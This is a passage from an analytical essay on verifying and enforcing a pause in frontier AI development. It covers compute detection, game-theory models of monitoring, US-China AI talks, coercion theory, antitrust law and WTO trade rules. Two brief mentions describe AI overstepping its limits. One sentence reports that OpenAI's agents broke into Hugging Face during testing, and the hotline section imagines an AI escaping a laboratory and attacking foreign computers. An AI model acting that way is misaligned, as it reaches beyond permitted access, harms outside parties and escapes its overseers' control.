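Smaller projects are much harder to find. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported using to train V3 need only about 1.4 megawatts, which would not stand out at an industrial site. A group of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored, draws about as much power as an electric shower. Undeclared chips are another problem. The middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 is nearly 70 times the number DeepSeek used. An agreement with inspectors would probably track chips better, but the first declaration could omit chips that arrived before the agreement began.

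Better algorithms make small projects more capable. If training methods kept improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues estimate, a model as capable as V3 would need only 10²² operations after a little over five years. Sixteen H100s could perform those in about a week, and the run would not exceed the level at which MIRI's treaty requires approval. The treaty limits research into training methods to prevent this, but those limits may be the hardest to check, since new ideas don't show up in satellite images.

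Inspectors also have to find out what the chips are doing, because a developer can use the same chips to serve customers or to train a stronger model. Plan A would allow training only in data centres that inspectors audit. But an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a training run is permitted may also learn how to copy it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, similarly think arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

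### How much monitoring the countries would pay for

Gan uses a game to ask whether two countries would pay for enough monitoring to keep a pause honest. It has four steps:

1. **Entry.** The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. **Monitoring.** If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance.
3. **Secret advance.** Each country either pauses or secretly continues, without seeing what the other chooses.
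4. **Response.** If monitoring exposes a secret advance in time, the other country can restart its own programme. Otherwise, the cheater gets away with it.

| Outcome | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly, and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These payoffs combine the value of survival (1), the value of strategic control (4, split equally unless one country wins), the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development. For example, a mutual pause carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and costs each country 0.2, so it is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each. Without monitoring, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

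A cheater gets a payoff of 3.2 if it isn't exposed in time and 1 if it is, because its rival then restarts. With a 32 percent chance of timely detection, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as honest restraint. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if it is far from perfect. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so this level of monitoring gives little protection against a government that values winning more than Gan assumes.

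The cost of monitoring depends on the response window, which is the time between the start of a secret advance and the point at which it can no longer be answered. If monitoring produces m findings a month on average and the window lasts w months, the chance of timely detection is

1 − e^(−mw).

Cooperation is possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by no more than cooperation raises it. A 32 percent chance of detecting cheating within a window of w months requires a monitoring level, m, of 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. In Gan's example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. With a 12-month window, that is about 0.86, well below the 1.5 that each country gains if both pause instead of racing.

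Much better detection would make the agreement not worth signing. By the same formulas, a 50 percent chance of catching a cheater within 12 months would lower each country's payoff by 1.56. Even when the countries can deter cheating and still gain from the agreement, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because each will cheat if it expects the other to.

### Why the window shrinks

During a pause in Gan's scenario, both countries stop making their AI more capable but keep building data centres, and their computing power doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and so closes the gap sooner. If the follower started at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, according to Gan's model of a halted leader. If it started two years later, it would need less than six months.

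| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The loss exceeds the gain from month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. A fixed inspection standard fails for the same reason. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret project would be in time to catch one started at the beginning of the pause, but not one started a year later.

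Several changes would move this date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
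| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. In Gan's model, it lowers the risk of catastrophe during a mutual pause from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. A country that cheats loses this benefit, so it has less reason to cheat. Halving the monitoring cost helps even more. By month 31.8, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

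These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Besides the 12-month catch-up time, the example assumes that the leader can restart immediately, that findings are always true, and that a secret advance by the leader would take 12 months to become decisive whenever it began during the pause. If growing computing power shortened that period too, cooperation could end at month 12.4. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a lasting defeat, although in Gan's scenario a leader that restarts on schedule still finishes first.

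The shrinking of the window is a more general result than the specific dates, because it comes from computing power growing while the models stand still. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would remove this cause, although secret progress in algorithms could still shrink the window. Slowing the follower would also help. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months to the initial catch-up time. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months, so better protection against copying and theft may add more time than chip controls do.

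Closely matched rivals have less time to detect and answer defection. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the countries would pay for. If the two were level, a secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement could work only if a small lead was harmless. Cooperation could last until month 12.4 if it took a 12-month lead to win, but could not begin if a six-month lead was enough.

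### Models that rivals cannot see

Companies face a similar problem because they use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their analysis of two firms that can either race at full speed or pace themselves to match progress on safety. Each firm sees its rival's capability only when the rival releases a model, so a firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can race unobserved for the length of the delay. If safety advances at half of full speed, a six-month delay lets that firm gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds.

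When the risk of disaster is too low for pacing to benefit the firms, no lag is short enough to sustain it. When the risk is high enough, the firms can pace whatever the lag. Between these cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Applying Fudenberg and Koh's formula to their earlier example, with a constant risk and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, gives these limits:

| Yearly risk of disaster when capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which firms can pace |
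|---|---|
| 1.6 percent | none |
| 1.7 percent | 3 months |
| 1.8 percent | 12 months |
| 2 percent | 2.6 years |
| 3 percent | 18 years |
| 3.4 percent | any |

In this example, the two months or so for which OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves would matter only if the risk was barely above the lower cutoff. If profits, danger and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the limits would be a tenth as long, so the same lag would matter more. The model also assumes that no firm can win outright during the lag and that unreleased AI models are harmless. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, which suggests that the second assumption is too optimistic.

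Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators, but this helps rivals detect defection sooner only if the evaluators tell them what they find. An evaluator who reports privately to the company may make its models safer without reassuring anyone else.

### Whether anyone would carry out the penalty

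Detection deters cheating only if the cheater expects a response. In Gan's game, the other country responds by restarting development, because racing is worth 1 and waiting only 0.6. But if a race had an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, as in the scenario behind the model, racing would be worth −0.2 by the same formula, while waiting would be worth at least 0. The honest country would do better to let the cheater go ahead, so its threat to restart would not be believable.

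Safety research during the pause can solve this problem by making a later race less dangerous. Using the scenario's own risks, Gan finds that the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months and monitoring becomes too expensive after 10.4, so an agreement would be stable for only about four months. A lower risk does not help much. If development at full speed had a 25 percent chance of causing catastrophe, the threat would be credible from the start, but the countries would gain so little from cooperating that they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

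Exclusion avoids this difficulty, since closing a market or withholding chips does not add another racer, but it hurts the countries that impose it. Suppose a country loses 3 by barring a careless developer, and this prevents harm worth 1 to each of ten countries, itself included. The ten together gain 7 from each country that acts, but the country itself loses 2, so it would rather leave the job to others. Trager and colleagues' certification plan deals with this by taking away the certificate of any country that fails to act. Even so, governments may not accept such losses for long. After about three years, the United States relaxed its chip controls on China without asking for restraint in AI.

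Members may also readmit a defector too soon. Keeping a developer out cannot undo its breach, and its former customers lose something each year it stays out, so a promise to behave better may be enough to persuade members to readmit it. In the earlier example, a developer gains 30 by defecting, has a 70 percent chance of being caught, and loses 10 for each year out of the market. Exclusion deters it only if it expects to be kept out for at least 4.3 years once caught. Members could shorten this time by requiring the developer to give up its gain before readmission, for example by deleting the forbidden model. However, inspectors could never be sure that no copy remained, and researchers would still know how they had built it.

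A penalty that takes years to have an effect works better in a slow race than in a fast one. An embargo on new chips leaves the defector with the chips it already has. In Gan's model, quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research at a given capability. If a country's computing power would otherwise have doubled every six months, an embargo would leave its research about 29 percent slower than it would have been after six months, and 50 percent slower after a year. With a response window of six to 12 months, an embargo might delay a secret project but probably would not stop it.

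### Sabotage as a faster response

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a faster threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that states could deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Fudenberg and Koh mention this proposal alongside Plan A, under which each side could destroy the other's new computing power. A successful attack could stop a project in days and would not require the attacker to resume its own risky research.

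Sabotage needs at least as much information as sanctions do, and a mistake would be far more dangerous. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is cheating, and that monitoring raises an alarm half the time if it is cheating and 5 percent of the time if it is not. When an alarm sounds, the chance that the rival is cheating is only about 34 percent. A government that restarted its research because of a false alarm would lose an agreement, but bombing a data centre because of one could start a war between nuclear powers.

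False information can bring countries close to war even without such a policy. According to War on the Rocks (2026), a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. Sabotage can also fail. A state that expected an attack could spread its chips over many sites or keep copies of its models elsewhere, and small projects, which are hard to find, would also be hard to destroy.

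### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a dialogue on AI during US-China trade talks in the United States. It was the first under the two countries' system of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi's state visit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

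China and the United States describe the agreement in slightly different terms. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence to exchange views on risks and benefits. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's account of the leaders' meeting adds that AI must remain under human control.

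On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange could help both countries make AI safer and would give their experts some practice in working together. Neither government would learn from it which models the other was building in secret.

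Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new limits on China's access to chips. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on one specific point: neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He added that their competition for AI supremacy would not affect this agreement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

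VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the military understanding. The understanding would also be difficult to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The two governments scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

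None of these steps limits AI development. War on the Rocks notes that the dialogue and incident channel have no means of verification or enforcement, and classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding between rivals. Neither government has promised to slow down, so inspectors would have no commitment to verify. The incident channel also relies on each side to report its own problems, and a government running a secret project would have good reason not to report them.

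The channel could still be useful when neither side is cheating. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, the United States could tell China that the attack was an accident. A government that saw suspicious activity could also ask about it before responding, which would make a false alarm less dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation.

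But such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. Progress can also be slow, as the hotline took 24 years to lead to permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk. To support a pause in AI development, the United States and China would have to move much faster from exchanging views to declaring their chips, admitting inspectors and agreeing on how to respond to a violation. Trump and Xi's next opportunity to discuss this is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

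## Whether exclusion is coercive, lawful and fair

Members of an AI agreement can deter defection only if they are ready to close markets, withhold chips or switch off models. These penalties also hurt people who have no part in the race. Whether members may impose them depends largely on what they already owed the target.

### Threats, offers and baselines

In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a baseline, which is what the other party could have expected without it. A threat leaves them worse off than the baseline if they refuse, while an offer leaves them better off if they accept and no worse off if they refuse.

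Suppose a club sells advanced chips only to states that limit how they train AI models. A state gains 4 from having the chips and loses 1 from accepting the limits.

| The state's choice | If its baseline is no chips | If its baseline is having chips |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the limits and buys chips | gains 3 | loses 1 |
| Refuses | no change | loses 4 |

The club's rule is a threat if the state it applies to had a claim to the chips, and otherwise it is an offer.

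Nozick notes that a baseline could be what normally happens or what morality requires. In one of his examples, a dealer who usually sells drugs to an addict for $20 one day refuses to supply them unless the addict beats someone up. The dealer has no duty to sell drugs, but the addict was counting on them, so Nozick calls this a threat. The same proposal from a stranger would be an offer. Where the normal and moral baselines differ, Nozick suggests using whichever the target prefers.

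Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) relies more heavily on morality. In his account, a proposal is coercive only if it leaves people no reasonable alternative and whoever makes it has no right to do so. A club entitled to withhold its chips would therefore not be coercing anyone, however badly the target needed them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted that several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue. Two people can thus agree about what a club does but disagree about whether it is coercive, because one compares the result with what the target had before and the other with what the target had a right to.

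A club that supplies advanced chips in return for restraint is most clearly making an offer rather than a threat when the state has never had such chips, because it takes nothing away. But the state might have bought chips elsewhere if the club did not exist. The United States and its allies dominate the supply of AI chips, so an agreement among them to sell only to members would remove almost every alternative. It is then fairer to compare the club's offer with what the state could have bought if each seller had decided alone.

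A state that loses chips it was already buying, as China did after October 2022, is closer to the addict whose regular dealer changes the terms. The seller can reply that no customer has a right to keep the same terms indefinitely. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised a similar objection to Nozick, which the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) illustrates with a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. The American chip controls are also unconditional, whereas coercion in Nozick's sense requires a condition that the target can meet. The controls are therefore not coercive in his sense, but they are hardly gentler, since China cannot end them by complying.

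The case for calling withdrawal a threat is strongest when a country's economy depends on a foreign model, for example because its hospitals, banks and tax offices have rebuilt their work around it. The provider may have had no duty to supply the model, but it encouraged customers to rely on it, and they cannot replace it quickly. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its strongest models, allies lost access too. Within a week, the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, cited the American moves as evidence that Europe needed technological sovereignty, MLex (2026) reported. A club that shares its models as a reward is at first making an offer, but after ten years of growing dependence, its power to switch them off may be a serious threat.

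### Coercing a party that endangers others

Even an outright threat can be justified. Governments threaten drunk drivers with prison because such drivers endanger people who never agreed to the risk. A developer racing to build advanced AI may endanger far more people without their consent. If a project has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is about 80 million, nearly all among people who had no say in the project.

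This argument depends on a risk that people estimate very differently. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The penalty should also fall mainly on those who create the danger, but closing trade with a whole country hurts its carmakers as well as its AI developers. The states that impose the penalty also have to accept the same limits, because if they shut out a rival's careless developers while their own race ahead, their own developers impose the risk instead.

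Nozick added in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people who forbid an activity that only might cause harm should compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. For example, someone with epilepsy who may not drive should be given money for taxis. By this reasoning, a poor country that gives up useful AI for everyone's safety is owed compensation, which could be a share of AI's benefits. But Nozick thought that someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on other people was owed nothing. Whether a developer deserves compensation for holding back therefore depends on whether frontier development is more like driving or Russian roulette.

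### When companies slow down together

Governments can pass laws that authorise exclusion, but developers that agree among themselves to slow down, or to exclude a rival that refuses, may be breaking the law.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause looks much like one, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

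*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) presents what Felstead calls the most developed proposal for such a pause. Under this proposal, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it. Other developers are told of the failure and stop work on similar models. They all resume only after the danger has been investigated and the models meet set safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions, and Felstead's analysis suggests how much legal risk each would carry in the United States.

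| Version | How a pause happens | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | each developer decides alone, under public pressure | low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | developers sign a contract with penalties | high, because a court may see an illegal limit on output |
| Mutual auditor | each developer signs separately with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | medium, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
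| Required pausing | a law obliges developers to pause | low, because they are obeying the law |

Felstead points out that the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause reliable would also prove an agreement between competitors. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient in an AI case, since the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company that wrongly expected leniency could owe three times the damage it caused.

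Punishing a company that refuses to join is even riskier, because competitors who agree to cut off another business may be guilty of a group boycott. In 1941, the Supreme Court upheld an order against a guild of dress designers that had refused to supply shops selling copies of their designs, even though the guild argued that it was fighting piracy. Since 1985, the Court has mostly reserved the strictest treatment for boycotts by businesses that have market power or control something their rivals need. The leading AI and cloud companies largely fit that description.

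Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, advise developers not to retaliate against those who stay out of a pause. They also suggest that cloud companies could cut off computing power during a pause, but this would be hard to reconcile with their advice if the companies acted together. In Han and colleagues' models, developers punish an unsafe rival by refusing to work with it. Under American law, developers take the least risk by each making this decision alone.

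On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI joined an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing the essay. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' statement of July 2026 as an earlier step. They accept that a company may slow down by itself and object only to companies agreeing to do so. They still have to prove that there was an agreement, and the companies' behaviour provides little evidence of one, since Anthropic kept releasing models while OpenAI paused.

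In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

American officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thinks existing law leaves room for safety work and has invited the companies to bring him their concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both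 officials' views. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

The US antitrust agencies have little current guidance on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. A 2014 statement lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, and a similar statement could cover information about flaws in AI models. Mondaq notes that such a statement would not necessarily settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development. Guidance also would not stop private plaintiffs or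 state attorneys general from suing. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that an existing statute on joint research offers only partial protection.

EU law reaches informal coordination more easily. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. In cases about pricing algorithms, the European Commission considers that exchanging information can be enough to count as a concerted practice, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could avoid antitrust problems by making separate commitments without discussing them, but in Europe developers would also have to be careful about what other information they shared. The treaty allows agreements that promote technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the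 benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and substantial competition remains. Developers would have to persuade the Commission that avoiding a disaster counts as such a benefit.

Felstead argues that a law requiring developers to stop at a dangerous level of capability would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. American companies may even lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, including lobbying meant to hurt competitors. Exclusion is therefore legally safest when governments impose it, but their trade bans have to satisfy international law.

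### Trade bans and the shrimp precedent

The United States, China and most other countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules give their exporters a legal claim to access one another's markets. A member that bans another's goods therefore takes away access it owed, unless a WTO exception applies.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade normally forbids members to ban imports or to treat similar goods from different members unequally. Trager and colleagues' proposed ban on goods from uncertified countries would do both. But Article XX permits measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably and are not disguised protection for local industry.

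The closest precedent is a US ban in the 1990s on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban served a legitimate aim under a related exception for conservation, but ruled against the way the United States applied it. American officials had demanded essentially the same programme everywhere, negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, and given rejected countries no proper hearing. The United States then agreed to certify countries whose own methods worked equally well, and in 2001 the ban survived a challenge from Malaysia. Governments that wanted an AI ban to survive a similar challenge would probably have to accept different national rules with the same effect, negotiate with every country affected and give reasons for each refusal.

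An AI ban would still be harder to defend, because a car engine designed with uncertified AI is no more dangerous than any other engine. Governments would have to show that banning the engine reduces a risk created in a distant data centre. They would also have less evidence of harm than the United States had in the shrimp-turtle dispute, when turtles were already drowning in nets. Governments could cite a 2001 ruling in which the WTO's Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos and confirmed that countries may choose their own level of health protection.

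A tariff on all of a non-member's goods, like the one in Nordhaus's climate club, fits trade rules worst, because most of those goods are unrelated to the danger. Nordhaus proposed changing trade law to permit such a tariff. Access to a model over the internet falls under a separate agreement on services, which has similar exceptions but guarantees market access only in the sectors each country has chosen to open.

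Governments could instead rely on Article XXI, which lets a member protect its essential security interests in a few situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that no panel may review a member's decision to invoke the article. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, although it accepted Russia's defence. In 2022, panels rejected the United States' security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A large country could likewise lose a case over AI, appeal, and keep its ban, so for now trade law does little to restrain powerful states or protect the states they exclude.

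### Rules written by those already ahead

Critics of Amodei's September essay saw it as an attempt to write the rules in Anthropic's favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing and auditing he wants the government to require. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Townhall's opinion piece *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), which welcomes Trump's opposition to regulation, warns that a slowdown would freeze competition and prop up a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI.

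The charge has some force because some costs are fixed. If audits and reports cost every developer $20 million a year, they equal 10 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $200 million, but only 0.1 percent for a company with sales of $20 billion.

Established companies have captured safety standards before. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join the association that writes the national electrical code and to vote against plastic conduit. The proposal to approve plastic failed by 394 to 390. In 1988, the Supreme Court let a plastic conduit maker's antitrust claim stand.

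The charge applies less well to the legislative principles that Amodei published in November. A compulsory wait before a developer uses a much more capable model to improve its successors hinders the leading developer most, and that is often Anthropic.

One reply to the critics is to exempt small firms. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, and most start-ups can ignore the law. But DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of that computation, and better training methods will let more capable models stay below the computation threshold. Lawmakers can lower it, but each reduction brings more small firms under rules designed for large ones. The exemption also doesn't help the challengers that incumbents have most reason to fear, which are those just large enough to be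 covered.

Published criteria would make favouritism easier to expose, because an excluded company could show that it had met them, but someone would still have to apply them honestly. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer could trigger a pause on false grounds to hold back its rivals, and that a lagging developer might want one to catch up. They recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers.

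Karpf doubts that the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would be independent. He argues that either the industry would pay them well or they would earn far less than the employees they work beside and eventually apply for jobs at the same companies. He compares them with Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of accounting fraud. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but Karpf points out that banks admit them because the government requires it. A public agency that appointed and paid the evaluators would answer much of this objection, though it would still have to recruit from a small field in which many people know one another.

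### States that did not write the rules

Excluded states make a similar complaint. According to Tom's Hardware, the state newspaper *China Daily* described Amodei's plan as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". China is powerful enough to demand changes or build its own chips, but most poorer states would have to accept the founders' terms or lose access.

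The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and was one of the models Trager and colleagues used, shows how this can work. It has about 40 members, mostly large or rich economies, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. It publishes a "grey list" of places with serious gaps, many of them poor. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being listed reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its national income. The criteria are public, and each listed country gets a plan of action. Many have completed their plans and left the list, though most of them had little say in the rules.

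Even if an AI agreement is open to any state that meets its standards, a state that joins in the fifth year accepts rules the founders wrote in the first. The founders could let later members vote on revisions, but if every state had an equal vote, states without frontier developers could outvote the few whose developers the agreement has to restrain, and those few would probably leave. MIRI's draft treaty prevents the United States and China from being outvoted by giving each a veto, which leaves other states with less influence.

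Poor states may also fail the standards because they cannot afford inspectors and engineers, even if nobody there is building dangerous AI. An agreement could automatically certify any state without large data centres. That would spare most poor countries the expense, but a developer could choose a certified state with weak supervision and build there before inspectors noticed. The organisation could instead pay for monitoring, though the state would then depend on outsiders to keep its certificate.

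### A coalition that keeps its power

A coalition that gained enough control over AI to stop defectors could keep that control after the danger had passed. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how such power arises in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks of finance and information tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon" effect) or cut others off (the "chokepoint" effect).

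One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union. It reconnected many of them in 2016, after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. In 2018, the United States abandoned that agreement and SWIFT cut off Iranian banks again, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying and European governments wanted to preserve the deal.

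Chip factories, cloud services and frontier models are hubs of the same kind. A company that monitors its model for misuse can also see what a foreign bank or ministry asks the model. A coalition could threaten to cut off chips to win a trade dispute unrelated to safety. If the coalition let its members keep advanced AI that everyone else had to give up, it would repeat the inequality that many states resent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

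A written route to readmission is meant to reassure excluded states, but it works only if the states that control the hub honor it. Iran followed such a route and lost its access again. Farrell and Newman expect threatened states to look for alternatives to the hub, as China is doing with chips, so a coalition that abuses its power may gradually lose it. This prospect does little to help a country too small to build an alternative.

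Shared control would do more to prevent abuse. Advanced chips depend on American designers, TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML, which builds the machines that print the chips. If excluding a country required the consent of all three governments, Washington could not do it alone. But all three are on the same side of the competition with China, so Beijing would not regard the arrangement as neutral. Giving China a veto would reassure it but would also let it block its own exclusion.

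The rules for ending an exclusion matter as much as those for starting one. Suppose a state has complied, and each of ten members independently has a 90 percent chance of voting to readmit it. If readmission requires all ten votes, the state has only a 35 percent chance. If the exclusion instead expires unless all ten vote to renew it, readmission is almost certain. Since 2014, the European Union has imposed many of its economic sanctions on Russia for six months at a time, and renewing them requires a unanimous vote. But a state that has not complied can also escape such an exclusion by winning over a single member.

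Votes and vetoes restrain the strongest members only while the others can resist them. A member with a decisive advantage could ignore any council. Other states would be better protected if they had their own chips and capable models before any member gained such an advantage, but this would also make it easier for one of them to defect.
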